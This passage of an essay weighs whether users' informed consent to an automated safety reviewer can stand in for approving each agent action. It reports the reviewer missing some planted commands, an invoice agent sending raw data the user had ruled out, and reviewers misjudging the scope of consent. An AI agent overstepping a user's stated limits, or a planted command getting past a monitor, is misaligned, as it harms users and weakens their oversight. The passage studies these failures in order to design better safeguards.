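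They also need to know roughly what the reviewer lets through. Someone who hears that it blocks dangerous actions might not expect it to miss one planted command in nine. Many people who knew this would still choose the reviewer over answering a hundred prompts a day, and that would be a reasonable and informed choice.

O'Neill's point about descriptions limits what such a choice covers. If the reviewer lets the invoice agent send the raw rows, the user has accepted the risk of a mistake but has not agreed to send the rows, which they had ruled out. Likewise, a patient who accepts the risk of surgical error does not consent to the error. If something goes wrong, the company therefore can't point to the user's choice of auto mode as permission for what the agent did.

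Still, without broad consent, users often approve prompts they haven't read. Informed consent to a good reviewer is worth more than that and protects them better. For ordinary actions that the user can undo, it can reasonably replace consent to each one.

The case is weaker when an action depends on a limit that only the user knows. A reviewer can recognise that deleting a production database is dangerous without knowing much about the user, but whether the auditor may have the raw rows depends entirely on what the user has allowed. Anthropic's reviewer most often misjudged the scope of the user's consent. Such actions should go back to the user when they are hard to reverse or affect other people. Fewer prompts alone will not ensure a careful answer, since the rule-writers in Yan's experiment approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.
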